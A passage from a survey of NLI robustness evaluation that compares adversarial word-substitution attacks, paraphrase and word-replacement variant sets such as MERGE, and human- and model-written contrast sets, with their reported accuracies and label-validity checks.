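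In the last row, the premise rules out *h*, so it entails $h^*$ if $\neg h\models h^*$, or equivalently, if $\neg h^*\models h$.

Zheng and Zhu exclude some edits that they consider unreliable, but this doesn't close either of the gaps. They do not turn neutral items into entailments or contradictions, because two sentences can be neutral for many reasons. They also avoid turning contradictions into neutral items, because sentences that annotators labelled contradictory may describe unrelated events.

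A correct condition helps only if the program applies it correctly. In one example, the premise says that many aliens drank some coke, and NatLogAttack changed "soda" to "alcohol" in the hypothesis to turn an entailment into a contradiction. Soda and alcohol are different drinks, but an alien can drink both, so the new item is neutral by strict logic. Other edits are valid but strange. NatLogAttack changed the hypothesis that a purple alien did not throw tennis balls by adding "on her cellphone" to the end. The new hypothesis follows from the original, because adding a detail after "not" weakens the claim.

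### Success rates after a human check

Zheng and Zhu count an attack as successful only if it misleads the model and a majority of at least three crowd workers choose the intended label. The table gives this confirmed success rate for label-preserving attacks on BERT and the average number of queries per successful attack.

| Attack | SNLI: confirmed success (%) | SNLI: queries | MultiNLI: confirmed success (%) | MultiNLI: queries |
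|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 34.5 | 58.4 | 37.3 | 74.7 |
| BERT-Attack | 31.6 | 76.4 | 37.4 | 86.5 |
| NatLogAttack | 35.7 | 42.8 | 39.7 | 50.1 |

NatLogAttack's lead in confirmed success is only one to two points here. The lead is larger on MED, a dataset built to test upward and downward positions, where it reached 56.9% and the next best attack reached 47.3%. Logical conditions therefore help most with the kind of sentence they describe. On ordinary NLI data, the clearer benefit is that NatLogAttack needs about a quarter to a third fewer queries than TextFooler.

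The figures for TextFooler are surprisingly low. Jin and colleagues' results imply that it misled BERT on about 95% of the SNLI items that BERT had labelled correctly. If 85% of those edits kept their labels, the confirmed rate should be about 81%, not the 34.5% that Zheng and Zhu found. Differences in procedure may explain part of the gap. Zheng and Zhu used another implementation that could edit both sentences, and they asked crowd workers for the intended label. Jin and colleagues asked two educated volunteers and measured agreement between versions. The estimates are so far apart that neither is a safe basis for assuming a validity rate in a new set.

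Some of the edits in Zheng and Zhu's comparison were clearly invalid. In one example, the original premise was that Betty lives in Berlin, and the hypothesis was that she lives in Germany. TextFooler changed the hypothesis to "Betty dies in Germany", and BERT-Attack replaced Berlin with Prague in the premise. In both cases the program recorded the label as entailment, so a model that correctly gave a different label would have been marked wrong.

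In the label-changing version of NatLogAttack, the model fails if it keeps its old answer. When the attack turned SNLI entailments into contradictions, its confirmed success rate against BERT was 37.9%, with an average of 1.0 queries. When it turned entailments into neutral items, the rate against RoBERTa was 56.8%, with an average of 2.6 queries. Zheng and Zhu conclude from the small number of queries that models are more vulnerable to this kind of attack.

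The query counts may also be low because the program can treat a correct answer as an error. If an edit fails to change the correct label, a model that keeps its answer is right, but the program counts it as misled and stops searching. The success rates are more reliable evidence because they exclude such items. Both models often missed real changes in the label, but the success rates aren't consistently higher than those for label-preserving attacks.

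### Tightening the constraints

Morris and colleagues tested how much of TextFooler's success depends on loose constraints. They first asked people whether its edits to film and restaurant reviews preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average was 3.28, close to "not sure". They then made a stricter version, TFAdjusted, which uses the same search but requires a similarity of at least 0.9 between each word and its replacement, and at least 0.98 between the original and edited sentences. They chose these thresholds using human judgements of meaning. TFAdjusted also rejects edits that add errors detected by a grammar checker.

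The stricter constraints removed most of the successful attacks. The table shows how often each version made BERT misclassify NLI items, and what happened when Morris and colleagues removed one constraint from TFAdjusted at a time.

| Constraints | SNLI success (%) | MultiNLI success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's original constraints | 94.5 | 95.1 |
| TFAdjusted | 7.2 | 14.8 |
| TFAdjusted without the word similarity constraint | 69.8 | 82.7 |
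| TFAdjusted without the sentence similarity constraint | 31.2 | 44.4 |
| TFAdjusted without the grammar check | 9.0 | 15.4 |

The word similarity threshold had by far the largest effect on the success rate. Checking for grammatical errors had little effect, although TextFooler had introduced them in 26.7% of its SNLI edits and 20.1% of its MultiNLI edits.

The 7.2% does not show that BERT makes few errors on validly edited SNLI items, because strict similarity thresholds also reject edits that are safe for NLI. Replacing "girl" with "person" in an ordinary entailed hypothesis cannot change the label, but the words may not be similar enough to pass. The thresholds also do not confirm the labels of the edits that remain. Morris and colleagues collected human ratings of TFAdjusted only for reviews, where the average rose to about 4 ("agree"). Even a high rating for meaning would not establish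 that an NLI label is correct.

The experiment does show that success rates are comparable only under the same constraints. Jin and colleagues reported 95.8% success for TextFooler against an older SNLI model, compared with 70.0% for an attack that used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters its best attempts. Morris and colleagues ran both search methods on film reviews with identical constraints. The genetic algorithm did slightly better, at 12.0% against 10.6% with the strict constraints and 95.0% against 91.1% with the loose ones, but it needed more than 40 times as many queries. TextFooler had appeared better because its constraints allowed edits that the older attack's constraints ruled out.

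### Attacks written by language models

More recent attacks rely more on trained models. *RL-ATTACK* (2026) trains an attacking model by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. It reduced BERT's accuracy to 2.03% on SNLI with 13 queries per item, and to 0.90% on MultiNLI's familiar genres with 15. A competing method that uses only the model's final answers needed 1,000 queries to reach 2.90% on the same MultiNLI items. *RL-ATTACK* is therefore very efficient, but BERT dates from 2018, so the result is weak evidence about newer models.

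The edits changed only 5.1% of the text on SNLI and 3.2% on MultiNLI, with average sentence similarities of 0.65 and 0.70. Neither measure shows that the original labels still hold, because a one-word change turned "a kid is running" from an entailment into a neutral hypothesis, and the similarity scores come from the same encoder that was insensitive on short sentences in TextFooler.

A language model can also check how similar the meanings are, but it may score rewrites too high. In *From Insight to Exploit*, Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025) built a system for spam and hate speech in which one language model rewrote texts and another scored them. They found that a Llama model gave high scores to rewrites containing only fragments of the original.

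*Learning What to Fail On* (2026) gives a language model an SNLI premise and a desired label, and prompts it to write a one-sentence hypothesis that fits them. The new hypothesis need not be related to the old one, so the logical conditions for replacing a hypothesis no longer apply. The label is the one the prompt requested, just as SNLI's first labels were the ones its writers intended. The language model may make more or fewer errors than those writers, but only an independent check of its hypotheses can measure its error rate.

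## Automatic variants made without searching for errors

A program can also edit items without searching for model errors. The builder generates several versions of each seed item, keeps those that pass checks chosen in advance, and only then tests models on them. Because the builder doesn't select edits for the errors they cause, the error rate estimates how often edits of that kind change a model's answer. This rate can be far lower than an attack suggests. TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy on SNLI to 4.0%, while the word replacements in MERGE (described below), which are made without searching for errors, lower BERT's accuracy by less than one percentage point.

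Creating the items first also means that every model is tested on the same ones. Aluguvelly (2026), in *When Informal Text Breaks NLI*, rewrote SNLI's validation items by rule before training any model. One version used slang ("friend" became "homie"), another replaced nouns and verbs with emoji, and a third added a filler such as "no cap" to the end of the hypothesis. ELECTRA-small scored 89.1% on the original items, 88.0% with slang, 80.9% with emoji and 80.2% with fillers. GPT-4o-mini scored 87.9% on the original items, 87.3% with slang, 83.0% with emoji and 86.3% with fillers.

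Aluguvelly reports no human check of the labels, and the emoji rule does not always preserve them. The same emoji can stand for "man", "boy" and "guy", so a contradiction between a sentence about a man and one about a boy can become two identical sentences. When a set is made without a search, its quality depends entirely on the checks.

### Paraphrased entailment pairs

Verma, Lal and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Paraphrastic Robustness in Textual Entailment Models*, used people for most of the checking. They started from the 2,400 test items of the first three RTE challenges, each labeled entailed or not entailed. They used a paraphrasing program built on the language model T5 to generate three new versions of every premise and hypothesis.

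| Stage | What was left |
|---|---|
| Generated paraphrases | 14,400 sentences |
| After removing those whose wording was too close to the original | 2,449 sentences |
| After crowd workers judged grammar and meaning | 1,350 sentences |
| After choosing the best paraphrases and pairing them with the original items | 1,178 groups |
| After the authors checked the labels | 1,126 groups |

Each final group consists of an original item and a version with a new premise, a new hypothesis or both. The first cut removed 83% of the sentences, but only because they were too similar to the originals to be interesting. The workers' 45% rejection rate is a better measure of the program's quality, although it includes rejections for bad grammar as well as for changed meaning.

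The last step is the most relevant to NLI. Workers had already approved every remaining paraphrase as close in meaning to its original, but Verma and colleagues found 52 groups (4%) in which the old label might no longer apply.

The models barely lost accuracy on the paraphrased items, but they changed their answers fairly often:

| Model | Accuracy on original items (%) | Accuracy on paraphrased items (%) | Answers changed (%) |
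|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors | 54.0 | 54.7 | 15.3 |
| BERT | 72.1 | 72.6 | 9.5 |
| RoBERTa | 83.8 | 82.6 | 8.0 |
| GPT-3 | 80.9 | 79.1 | 10.1 |

The two measures differ because changes in opposite directions cancel out in accuracy. RoBERTa changed 5.5% of its correct answers and 20.9% of its wrong ones. Because there are only two labels, changing a wrong answer makes it right, so about 52 answers became wrong and 38 became right, a net loss of 14 correct answers.

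BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-3 changed their answers about four to five points more often when both sentences were new than when only one was. Only 122 groups have two new sentences, so the size of that gap is uncertain.

### Letting the tested model judge equivalence

Arakelyan, Liu and Augenstein (2024), in *Semantic Sensitivities and Inconsistent Predictions*, automated the check. They used the language model flan-t5-xl to rephrase each hypothesis $h$ while preserving its meaning. They kept a new hypothesis $h'$ only if the NLI model under test predicted that $h$ entails $h'$ and that $h'$ entails $h$, and they continued until they had five versions of each hypothesis. Two people then judged a sample of 100 pairs and marked 99% as equivalent.

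This procedure uses the target model but doesn't search for its errors, because the model isn't given the premise during filtering. Each model gets its own set of variants, which makes comparisons between models less exact. If a model wrongly treats "kid" and "girl" as equivalent, the filter would also accept replacing one with the other.

Even then, the test would reveal a fault. If a model predicts that two hypotheses entail each other but, given the same premise, labels one "entailment" and the other "neutral", its answers are inconsistent whether or not the hypotheses are equivalent. The high rate of human agreement matters for the further claim that the model's new answer is wrong.

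Arakelyan and colleagues tested six models trained on MultiNLI, each only on items it had first answered correctly. On average, at least one of an item's five variants changed the model's answer for 12.9% of MultiNLI items and 16.5% of SNLI items. These rates are not comparable with the 5.5% for RoBERTa above, which comes from one paraphrase per group. The share of individual MultiNLI variants that changed the answer could be anywhere from 2.6%, if only one variant did so for each affected item, to 12.9%, if all five did.

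They also report that about half of the changes on MultiNLI were to the opposite label, but they count every change from neutral as one of these. Among items labelled entailment, 13.4% had at least one changed answer, but only 2.8% had a switch to contradiction. Among items labelled contradiction, 11.2% had at least one changed answer and 3.7% had a switch to entailment. Most of the inconsistency on these items was therefore between neutral and one of the other labels.

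### MERGE

Paraphrasing changes sentence structure and the number of words that the premise and hypothesis share, and either change could cause an error. *MERGE* (Zgreabăn, Deoskar and Abzianidze, 2025) keeps both constant by replacing one word that appears in both sentences with the same new word in each. A 2026 revision adds MultiNLI and two larger language models.

The replacements come from masked language models, which predict a hidden word from the words around it. BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT and ELECTRA, each in two sizes, proposed up to 200 words for every shared noun, verb or adjective. A replacement had to pass these filters:

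- **Probability:** a model that proposes the new word must consider it more likely than the original word, in both the premise and the hypothesis.
- **Word class:** a noun must replace a noun, a verb a verb, and an adjective an adjective.
- **Non-repetition:** the new word must not already occur in either sentence.

Zgreabăn and colleagues discarded seed items with fewer than 20 remaining replacements. This left 2,222 of SNLI's roughly 10,000 test items, with an average of 77 variants each. About half of these seeds are entailments and only a fifth are contradictions, so the set does not represent SNLI as a whole.

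### Why replacing both words usually works

In the earlier example of a kid with a red hat, replacing "kid" with "girl" in only the hypothesis changed the label from entailment to neutral. Replacing it in both sentences preserves the label, because "A girl with a red hat is running" entails "A girl is running". The hypothesis only leaves out the hat, so the entailment would also hold if both sentences were about a man or a horse.

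In general, write the premise and hypothesis as $p(w)$ and $h(w)$, where *w* is the shared word. If

$$p(X)\models h(X)\quad\text{for every permitted word }X,$$

then any replacement preserves the entailment. The same reasoning applies to a contradiction, with $\neg h(X)$ in place of $h(X)$. Restricting the edits to shared words makes this condition more likely to hold. If a premise mentions a dog and the hypothesis mentions an animal, the inference depends on the word "dog", but MERGE leaves "dog" alone because it is not in the hypothesis.

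Some inferences depend on the word that the premise and hypothesis share. In one of Zgreabăn and colleagues' examples, the premise is that a dog is biting on a broom, and the hypothesis is that an animal is biting a broom. Replacing "biting" with "running" in both sentences breaks the entailment, because running on a broom is not the same as running a broom.

Neutral items have no comparable guarantee, even when the inference does not depend on the word's meaning. A neutral label means that the premise does not determine whether the hypothesis is true with the original word, but it may do so with a new word. The one clear change of label in the first round of checking happened this way, when a replacement produced "The short player is tall" and turned a neutral item into a contradiction.

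Another problem arises when the new word is related to something else in the sentence. *Minimal Expression Replacement GEneralization test for NLI* (2025), the slides of a talk on MERGE, illustrates it with swimmers:

| Change | Premise | Hypothesis | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed item | Two dogs and three boys swim. | Only three boys swim. | Entailment |
| "boys" → "dogs" | Two dogs and three dogs swim. | Only three dogs swim. | Contradiction |
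| "boys" → "animals" | Two dogs and three animals swim. | Only three animals swim. | Contradiction |

The non-repetition filter blocks "dogs" because the premise already contains it. It does not block "animals", even though the two dogs are animals, so at least five animals swim. A narrower word can also cause problems. If "poodles" replaced "boys", the label would depend on whether the two dogs were also poodles.

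Rejecting new words that are related to other words in the item would catch these cases but not the reverse. If the seed item is the last row of the table, labelled "contradiction", changing "animals" back to "boys" produces an entailment. The check would miss this because "boys" is unrelated to "dogs", and the problem comes from removing "animals". Zgreabăn and colleagues consider such failures possible but improbable.

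### How many variants were good

The authors rated samples of variants from 1 (poor) to 5 (good), once for fluency and once for whether the reasoning still supported the seed's label. A variant counted as "good" if its two scores added up to at least 9. After a first round, they dropped one of the language models, BART, because its suggestions were worse. In a new sample of 100 SNLI variants, 91% were good (Wilson interval 84% to 95%). One author rated 800 MultiNLI variants, and at least 98% were good.

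These are not strictly validity rates. A variant could fail for being strange, such as one where a man is "slung into the ear", even if its label was still correct. On the other hand, the raters assumed the seed item's label was right and checked only whether the edit had preserved it.

That assumption sometimes fails. For 31 of the SNLI seeds, no fine-tuned model in the 2025 version answered any variant correctly. Zgreabăn and colleagues inspected these seeds and agreed with the gold label for only 29% of them. When a seed's label is doubtful, all its variants inherit it. In one disputed seed, a mother and her boy are riding in a bumper car, and the hypothesis places them at an amusement park. Three of SNLI's five annotators chose entailment and two chose neutral, the label Zgreabăn and colleagues prefer.

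### Seed-variant accuracy

MERGE scores each seed item's variants as a group. Let $a_i$ be the share of seed *i*'s variants that a model labels correctly. Seed-variant accuracy at a threshold *t* is the share of the *n* seeds for which the model reaches that threshold:

$$\mathrm{SV}(t)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[a_i\ge t].$$

The bracket counts 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Suppose two models each face four seeds with four variants per seed:

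| | Correct variants per seed | Average accuracy | SV(50%) | SV(75%) | SV(100%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4, 4, 4, 0 | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Model B | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 75% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The average accuracy is the same, but Model A is completely consistent within each seed and Model B never is.

For their main results, Zgreabăn and colleagues drew 20 variants per seed, repeated the draw ten times and averaged the scores. They focus mainly on the 90% threshold, which allows two wrong answers in 20 because about 9% of the variants were not good. The table gives results, in percent, for five of the 13 fine-tuned models in the 2025 version. The last column shows the threshold at which seed-variant accuracy is closest to the model's accuracy on the seeds.

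| Model | Accuracy on seeds | Average accuracy on variants | SV(90%) | Matching threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 89.6 | 88.9 | 84.7 | 59 |
| RoBERTa-base | 90.1 | 89.2 | 85.6 | 47 |
| DeBERTa-v3-large | 91.9 | 91.0 | 87.0 | 54 |
| OPT-1.3b | 90.5 | 89.1 | 81.9 | 58 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 92.2 | 91.2 | 87.4 | 57 |

Average accuracy on the variants is within 1.4 points of accuracy on the seeds for all 13 models. The matching thresholds range from 47% to 59%, and in the revised version most are close to 50% on both SNLI and MultiNLI. Most models therefore fall below their seed accuracy once they must get more than about half of a seed's variants right. Zgreabăn and colleagues take this as evidence that the models generalise poorly.

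A matching threshold near the middle of the range is unsurprising, even when few of a model's answers change. Seed-variant accuracy never rises as *t* increases, and the area under its curve equals average accuracy on the variants. If that average is close to the accuracy on the seeds, the curve must start above the seed accuracy and cross below it at the matching threshold, unless the model is perfectly consistent. A high matching threshold also doesn't guarantee a small loss at stricter thresholds, since OPT-1.3b has one of the highest but loses 8.6 points at the 90% threshold, more than any other model.

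The loss at the 90% threshold is more informative. It ranges from 4.3 to 8.6 points, and some of it may come from bad variants, because they won't be evenly distributed across seeds. If 9% of variants are bad and they occur at random, about a quarter of the seeds will have three or more among their 20. On average, models met the 90% threshold for about 93% of the seeds they had answered correctly, which also suggests that the inconsistency is modest.

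### What affects the scores

A language model that proposes replacements might give an advantage to NLI models built from it, since the same words may be easy for both. Zgreabăn and colleagues tested this by comparing the scores of NLI models based on BERT, RoBERTa, ELECTRA and ALBERT on variants from their own base model, another size of that model, and unrelated models. They found no consistent bias. Variants from unrelated models were easier at thresholds up to about 70% but harder above 80%. The groups differed greatly in size, which may explain the result above 80%, but the test does not rule out a small bias at strict thresholds. Any such bias would have a limited effect on the whole set, because 79% of the SNLI replacements were suggested by at least two of the language models.

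Removing the probability or word-class filter lowered the scores. The 2025 version attributes the drop mainly to the greater variety of replacements, while the revision places more weight on their lower plausibility. The experiment changed both at once, so it cannot separate their effects.

Surprisingly, at very strict thresholds, the models did better when the shared words were replaced with scrambled letters than with real words. This fits the idea that models can solve many of the items without knowing what the shared word means. It also suggests that real replacement words sometimes mislead models through their associations.

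### Larger models

The language models in the revised version of MERGE, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Gemma 2 with 9 billion, are small by current standards. The closest evidence on larger models comes from *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (Gu and Chen, 2026). Gu and Chen used templates to write 350 logic questions with four reformulations each, then checked the questions and answers by hand. Some reformulations reverse the correct answer, so this is only partly a test of label-preserving edits. The table gives the share of original questions that each model answered correctly, the share for which it answered all five versions correctly, and the share for which it answered both the original and a passive-voice rewording correctly.

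| Model | Original question (%) | All five versions (%) | Original and passive (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9 | 60.3 | 98.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9 | 86.6 | 98.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1 | 86.9 | 94.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9 | 89.4 | 94.3 |
| o4-mini | 98.6 | 96.9 | 99.7 |

The passive rewording most resembles a MERGE variant because it doesn't change the reasoning, and it caused few errors. Only 300 questions have a passive version, so o4-mini's last figure can exceed its first. Double negatives caused more errors, as did contrapositives, which turn "if A then B" into "if not B then not A". Extra reasoning did not always help. With its reasoning effort set to high, GPT-5.4 improved on nested negation but wrongly answered "cannot be determined" to 119 of the 250 questions about "all" and "some".

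Verma and colleagues found that ordinary paraphrases can change smaller models' answers without much effect on their accuracy, and the same can happen with large models. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), which tests question answering, reports that GPT-4.1's accuracy on one dataset fell by only 0.9 points under paraphrase, but its answers differed for 13.9% of the questions.

A large model could also do well on MERGE without doing the inference, because the variants keep most of the clues in the seed items by design. A clue such as "nobody" usually appears only in the hypothesis, so MERGE doesn't replace it. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) shows that current language models can exploit such clues. With every noun deleted from the NLI items, GPT-4o kept 56% of its above-chance accuracy on MultiNLI but only 26% on ANLI, whose writers tried to mislead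 strong models.

Having seen MultiNLI in training does not seem to explain why language models keep some of their accuracy on it when the nouns are removed. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis used two language models to write new items from recent Wikipedia text, some in MultiNLI's style and some without its best-known clues, and volunteers confirmed the labels. They then tested eight other models, none of which could have seen either kind of item before. When the nouns were removed, all eight kept more of their accuracy on the MultiNLI-style items than on the others.

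## Contrast sets: small edits that change the label

MERGE and the paraphrase tests use edits intended to keep the label, so a model can pass them by being insensitive to the edits. A contrast set is a group of small edits to one seed item, most of which change its label, so it reveals this insensitivity.

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* that researchers who release a dataset should also write contrast sets for its test items, and did so for ten existing datasets. One of these, NLVR2, asks whether a sentence is true of two photos. In one example, the original sentence correctly describes two similarly coloured chow dogs as face to face in one image. Changing "two" to "three", or "chow dogs" to "cats", makes it false.

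The edits are small so that the new item keeps any annotation artifacts in the seed item. A model that relies on those artifacts will tend to give both items the same answer, which can be right for at most one of them.

Gardner and colleagues recommend first listing the abilities that the dataset should test, then drawing seed items at random and editing them to test those abilities. They prefer to have the dataset's authors make the edits rather than crowd workers, who may not know which abilities matter. They also prefer people to programs, because a program that reliably changes the label would usually need to be able to do the task already. The people editing don't consult a model, since that would tailor the set to one model's faults.

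Gardner and colleagues call adversarial examples "almost the methodological opposite" of contrast sets. Adversarial examples change a model's answer but keep the correct label, whereas contrast sets usually change the correct label, regardless of how any model answers. The label-flipping form of NatLogAttack shares a feature with each, since it changes the correct label but still queries the target model.

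### Contrast consistency

Formally, a contrast set $C(x)$ for a seed item *x* is a sample from

$$\{(x',y')\;:\;d(x,x')<\epsilon\},$$

where $y'$ is the correct label of $x'$, *d* measures the distance between two items, and $\epsilon$ is a small number. In practice, Gardner and colleagues use no formula for *d* and let experts judge what counts as a small edit.

Contrast consistency is the share of sets in which the model labels every item correctly, including the seed item. It resembles seed-variant accuracy at a threshold of 100%, except that the correct label varies within a set. The invented example below has the premise "Two children are eating apples".

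| Hypothesis | Correct label | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Two children are eating fruit. *(seed)* | Entailment | Entailment |
| Two children are eating green fruit. | Neutral | Neutral |
| Two children are eating fruit for breakfast. | Neutral | **Entailment** |
| Two children are eating nothing but bread. | Contradiction | Contradiction |
| No children are eating fruit. | Contradiction | Contradiction |

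The model gets four of the five examples right but fails the set. If it made one such mistake in every set of five, its accuracy would be 80% and its contrast consistency would be zero.

### Results on ten datasets

Most edits took one to three minutes, so 1,000 items took 17 to 50 hours. Sentence parsing took 15 minutes per item. The table shows five of the ten datasets. Scores are percentages, except DROP's first two, which are F1 scores.

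| Dataset | Task | Seed items | Edited items | Contrast consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PERSPECTRUM | Does a statement support or oppose a claim? | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
| IMDb | Is a film review positive? | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| BoolQ | Yes/no questions about a passage | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| DROP | Questions requiring arithmetic or sorting | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| UD English | What does a prepositional phrase modify? | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |

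Consistency can't exceed accuracy on the seed items, so a low figure is not surprising by itself. Each IMDb set has one seed and one edited review. If errors on the two were unrelated, the model would get both right 79% of the time (0.938 × 0.842), which is almost exactly the observed figure. For the parser, the same calculation gives 30%, well above the actual 17.3%. It tended to get one version right and the other wrong, as a model would if it gave both the same answer. For example, the correct parse connects "with" to "talks" in "They demanded talks with local US commanders" but to "demanded" in "They demanded talks with great urgency". Gardner and colleagues conclude that the parser consistently favors one of the two words and almost never switches to suit the rest of the phrase.

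To check whether the edited items were harder, members of the team answered items from four datasets that other members had edited. They scored 0.4 to 6.8 points lower on the edited items than on the originals. Their largest drop was on Quoref, a reading comprehension dataset on which the model's score fell by 15.1 points, so some of the model's drop there may come from harder or less clear items.

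None of the ten datasets is SNLI or MultiNLI. PERSPECTRUM is the closest to NLI, and it had the smallest drop.

### Revised SNLI items

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, had already used crowd workers to collect label-changing edits for SNLI. They started with 2,500 pairs with balanced labels. Some workers rewrote the hypothesis to fit each of the two other labels, leaving the premise unchanged. Others rewrote the premise and left the hypothesis unchanged, so each original pair yielded four new ones. Workers were told to keep the sentences coherent and avoid unnecessary changes.

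| Edited sentence | Before | After | Other sentence | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | Students are indoors. | Students are on the soccer field. | Students are inside of a lecture hall. | Entailment → contradiction |
| Premise | An elderly woman in a crowd pushing a wheelchair. | An elderly person in a crowd pushing a wheelchair. | There is an elderly woman in a crowd. | Entailment → neutral |
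| Premise | A woman is cutting something with scissors. | A woman is reading something about scissors. | A woman uses a tool. | Entailment → contradiction |

Three other workers then judged whether each label was right. Kaushik and colleagues followed the workers' decision if it was unanimous, and otherwise decided themselves. They kept a seed item only if all four of its revisions passed, which removed about 9% of the data and left 1,600 revised test items. Some labels are still debatable. By strict logic, the scissors item is neutral, because someone reading about scissors could also be using a tool.

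A revision took about four minutes and cost $0.65, and each check cost $0.15. With three checks, that is $1.10 per item.

The table gives percent accuracy for BERT and a smaller network that sees only the hypothesis, both trained on all of SNLI.

| Model | Original items | Revised hypotheses | Revised premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 90.4 | 74.3 | 54.3 |
| Hypothesis-only network | 69.0 | 53.2 | 15.4 |

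The last figure is far below chance, and a short calculation explains why. In the revised-premise set, each hypothesis appears twice, with the two labels it did not have originally. A model that sees only the hypothesis must give the same answer both times. If that answer was right for the seed item, it is now wrong twice. If it was wrong for the seed item, it is now right exactly once. A model with accuracy *a* on the seed items should therefore score

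$$\frac{1-a}{2}=\frac{1-0.690}{2}=15.5\%.$$

Across the seed item and its two revised premises, such a model always averages exactly one third, whatever artifacts it has learned.

Revised hypotheses lack this protection, because the workers who write them can add new clues. The hypothesis-only network scored 53.2% on the revised hypotheses, compared with 34.6% for always choosing the most common label. "No" was again among the words that workers most often added when turning an entailment into a contradiction. These clues may partly explain why BERT scored 20 points higher on revised hypotheses than on revised premises.

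Kaushik and colleagues also trained BERT on about 8,300 items, either all original or mostly revised. Training on the mostly revised data raised BERT's accuracy on revised premises from 44.6% to 64.6%, but lowered it on original items from 77.8% to 73.5%. Some of that loss is expected, because the artifacts that the revised data contradict still help on ordinary SNLI items.

### Changing labels with a formal grammar

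Li, Shengshuo and colleagues (2020), in *Linguistically-Informed Transformations (LIT)*, automated label changes with the English Resource Grammar, a computer grammar of English that linguists spent more than twenty years writing. Their program, LIT, works in four steps:

1. A parser uses the grammar to turn a sentence into a formal representation of its structure and meaning.
2. A rule changes one feature of that representation, such as the tense.
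3. The same grammar turns the result back into sentences, which rules out most ungrammatical ones.
4. The language model GPT-2 picks the most natural version.

Separate rules assign the new labels. Adding "may" to the premise makes entailments and contradictions neutral, since "Alice may be driving a car" doesn't establish that she is. Putting one sentence in the past and the other in the future does the same. Rewriting a sentence in the passive or as an it-cleft ("It is Alice who is driving a car") keeps the label.

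LIT could transform only about a fifth of the pairs in SNLI and MultiNLI, and its label rules have exceptions. Li and colleagues note that "Alice died" still contradicts "Alice will be eating", despite the difference in tense. The rule for "may" can also fail when the hypothesis concerns another part of the sentence. For example, "A man in a red hat may be running" still entails that a man has a hat. Three experts judged 100 transformed pairs and agreed with 92% of the labels for label-preserving edits but only 76% for label-changing ones.

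The table gives the percent accuracy of RoBERTa-large on MultiNLI items. The last column is for a model also trained on LIT items.

| Edit | Before the edit | After the edit | After the edit, with LIT training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive in both sentences | 95.3 | 91.0 | 91.9 |
| It-cleft in both sentences | 91.9 | 85.2 | 89.8 |
| "May" added to the premise | 90.9 | 15.1 | 99.1 |
| Past premise, future hypothesis | 91.6 | 42.0 | 99.6 |
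| Future premise, past hypothesis | 93.2 | 5.4 | 99.1 |

The model mostly failed to respond to "may" and to changes of tense, and wrong labels can explain only part of this. But the 99% scores after training are not evidence of understanding. If about a quarter of the labels are wrong, a model can reach 99% only by reproducing the rule's mistakes. Every label-changing edit also produces a neutral item, so the model could have learned to answer "neutral" whenever it saw "may" or mismatched tenses, as Li and colleagues acknowledge.

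Scores on LIT sets also depend on the mix of edits. RoBERTa-large scored 46.3% on the SNLI items from the original LIT paper without extra training. Petrov (2025), in *From Superficial Patterns to Semantic Understanding*, used LIT to make 14,363 SNLI items, and ELECTRA-small, a much smaller model, scored 74.9% on them. Training on a fifth of these items raised its accuracy on the rest to 90.7%. In one of Petrov's examples, the premise is that friends are hiking up a rocky mountain trail, and the hypothesis is that people are hiking on a forest trail. The pair is labeled contradiction, but mountain trails often run through forests, so neutral is a better answer.

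### Contrast sets written by language models

A language model can make a wider range of edits than a grammar, but someone still has to establish the new labels. *Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation* (2024) calls its generated items contrast sets but includes only edits meant to keep the label, because label changes were hard to validate without human annotators. *Beyond Surface Forms* (2026), which edits logic problems, includes fewer label-changing edits than label-preserving ones, since a new answer often requires substantially different reasoning.

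Lin (2025), in *Enhancing NLP Robustness and Generalization through LLM-Generated Contrast Sets*, took 500 SNLI test items for each label and had Gemini 1.5 Pro rewrite each hypothesis twice, once for each of the other two labels, with as few changes as possible. This produced 3,000 items in 90 minutes. At three minutes per item, a person would need 150 hours.

Lin reviewed a random 10% of the items by hand and judged the quality high enough to skip further checks, but does not report how many errors turned up, so the set's error rate is unknown. If all 300 reviewed items had been correct, the upper limit of the 95% Wilson interval for that rate would be about 1.3%. ELECTRA-small's accuracy fell only from 89.0% on the SNLI test items to 83.2% on the generated ones, so wrong labels on an extra 6% of items could account for the whole drop.

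After Lin added the 3,000 items to the training data, the model scored 90.6% on them, but it had been trained on their labels. Accuracy on a second generated set is better evidence, and it rose from 85.0% to 87.9%.

There is some evidence that language models can change SNLI labels reliably. In *Truth or Twist?*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested five language models with two prompting methods and had people label 45 edited SNLI items from each combination. According to the human labels, every edit changed the original label. This standard is weaker than the one for Lin's set, because the new label only had to differ from the old one, not match a requested label. Agreement between annotators across the study's three datasets was also only moderate (kappa 0.55). When other models labeled the SNLI edits, they detected a change in only 38 to 86% of them, so using one of these models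 as a filter could discard many good items.

A contrast set with correct labels can still be easy. In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo recreate parts of two reading comprehension datasets, including their contrast sets. Language researchers often preferred the generated edits because these followed the instructions more closely than the human ones did. But the generated sets were usually easier for models. On questions about negation, o3-mini answered every question correctly in 41.9% of the human-written groups and 52.3% of the generated ones. GPT-4o did so in 37.2% and 47.7%.

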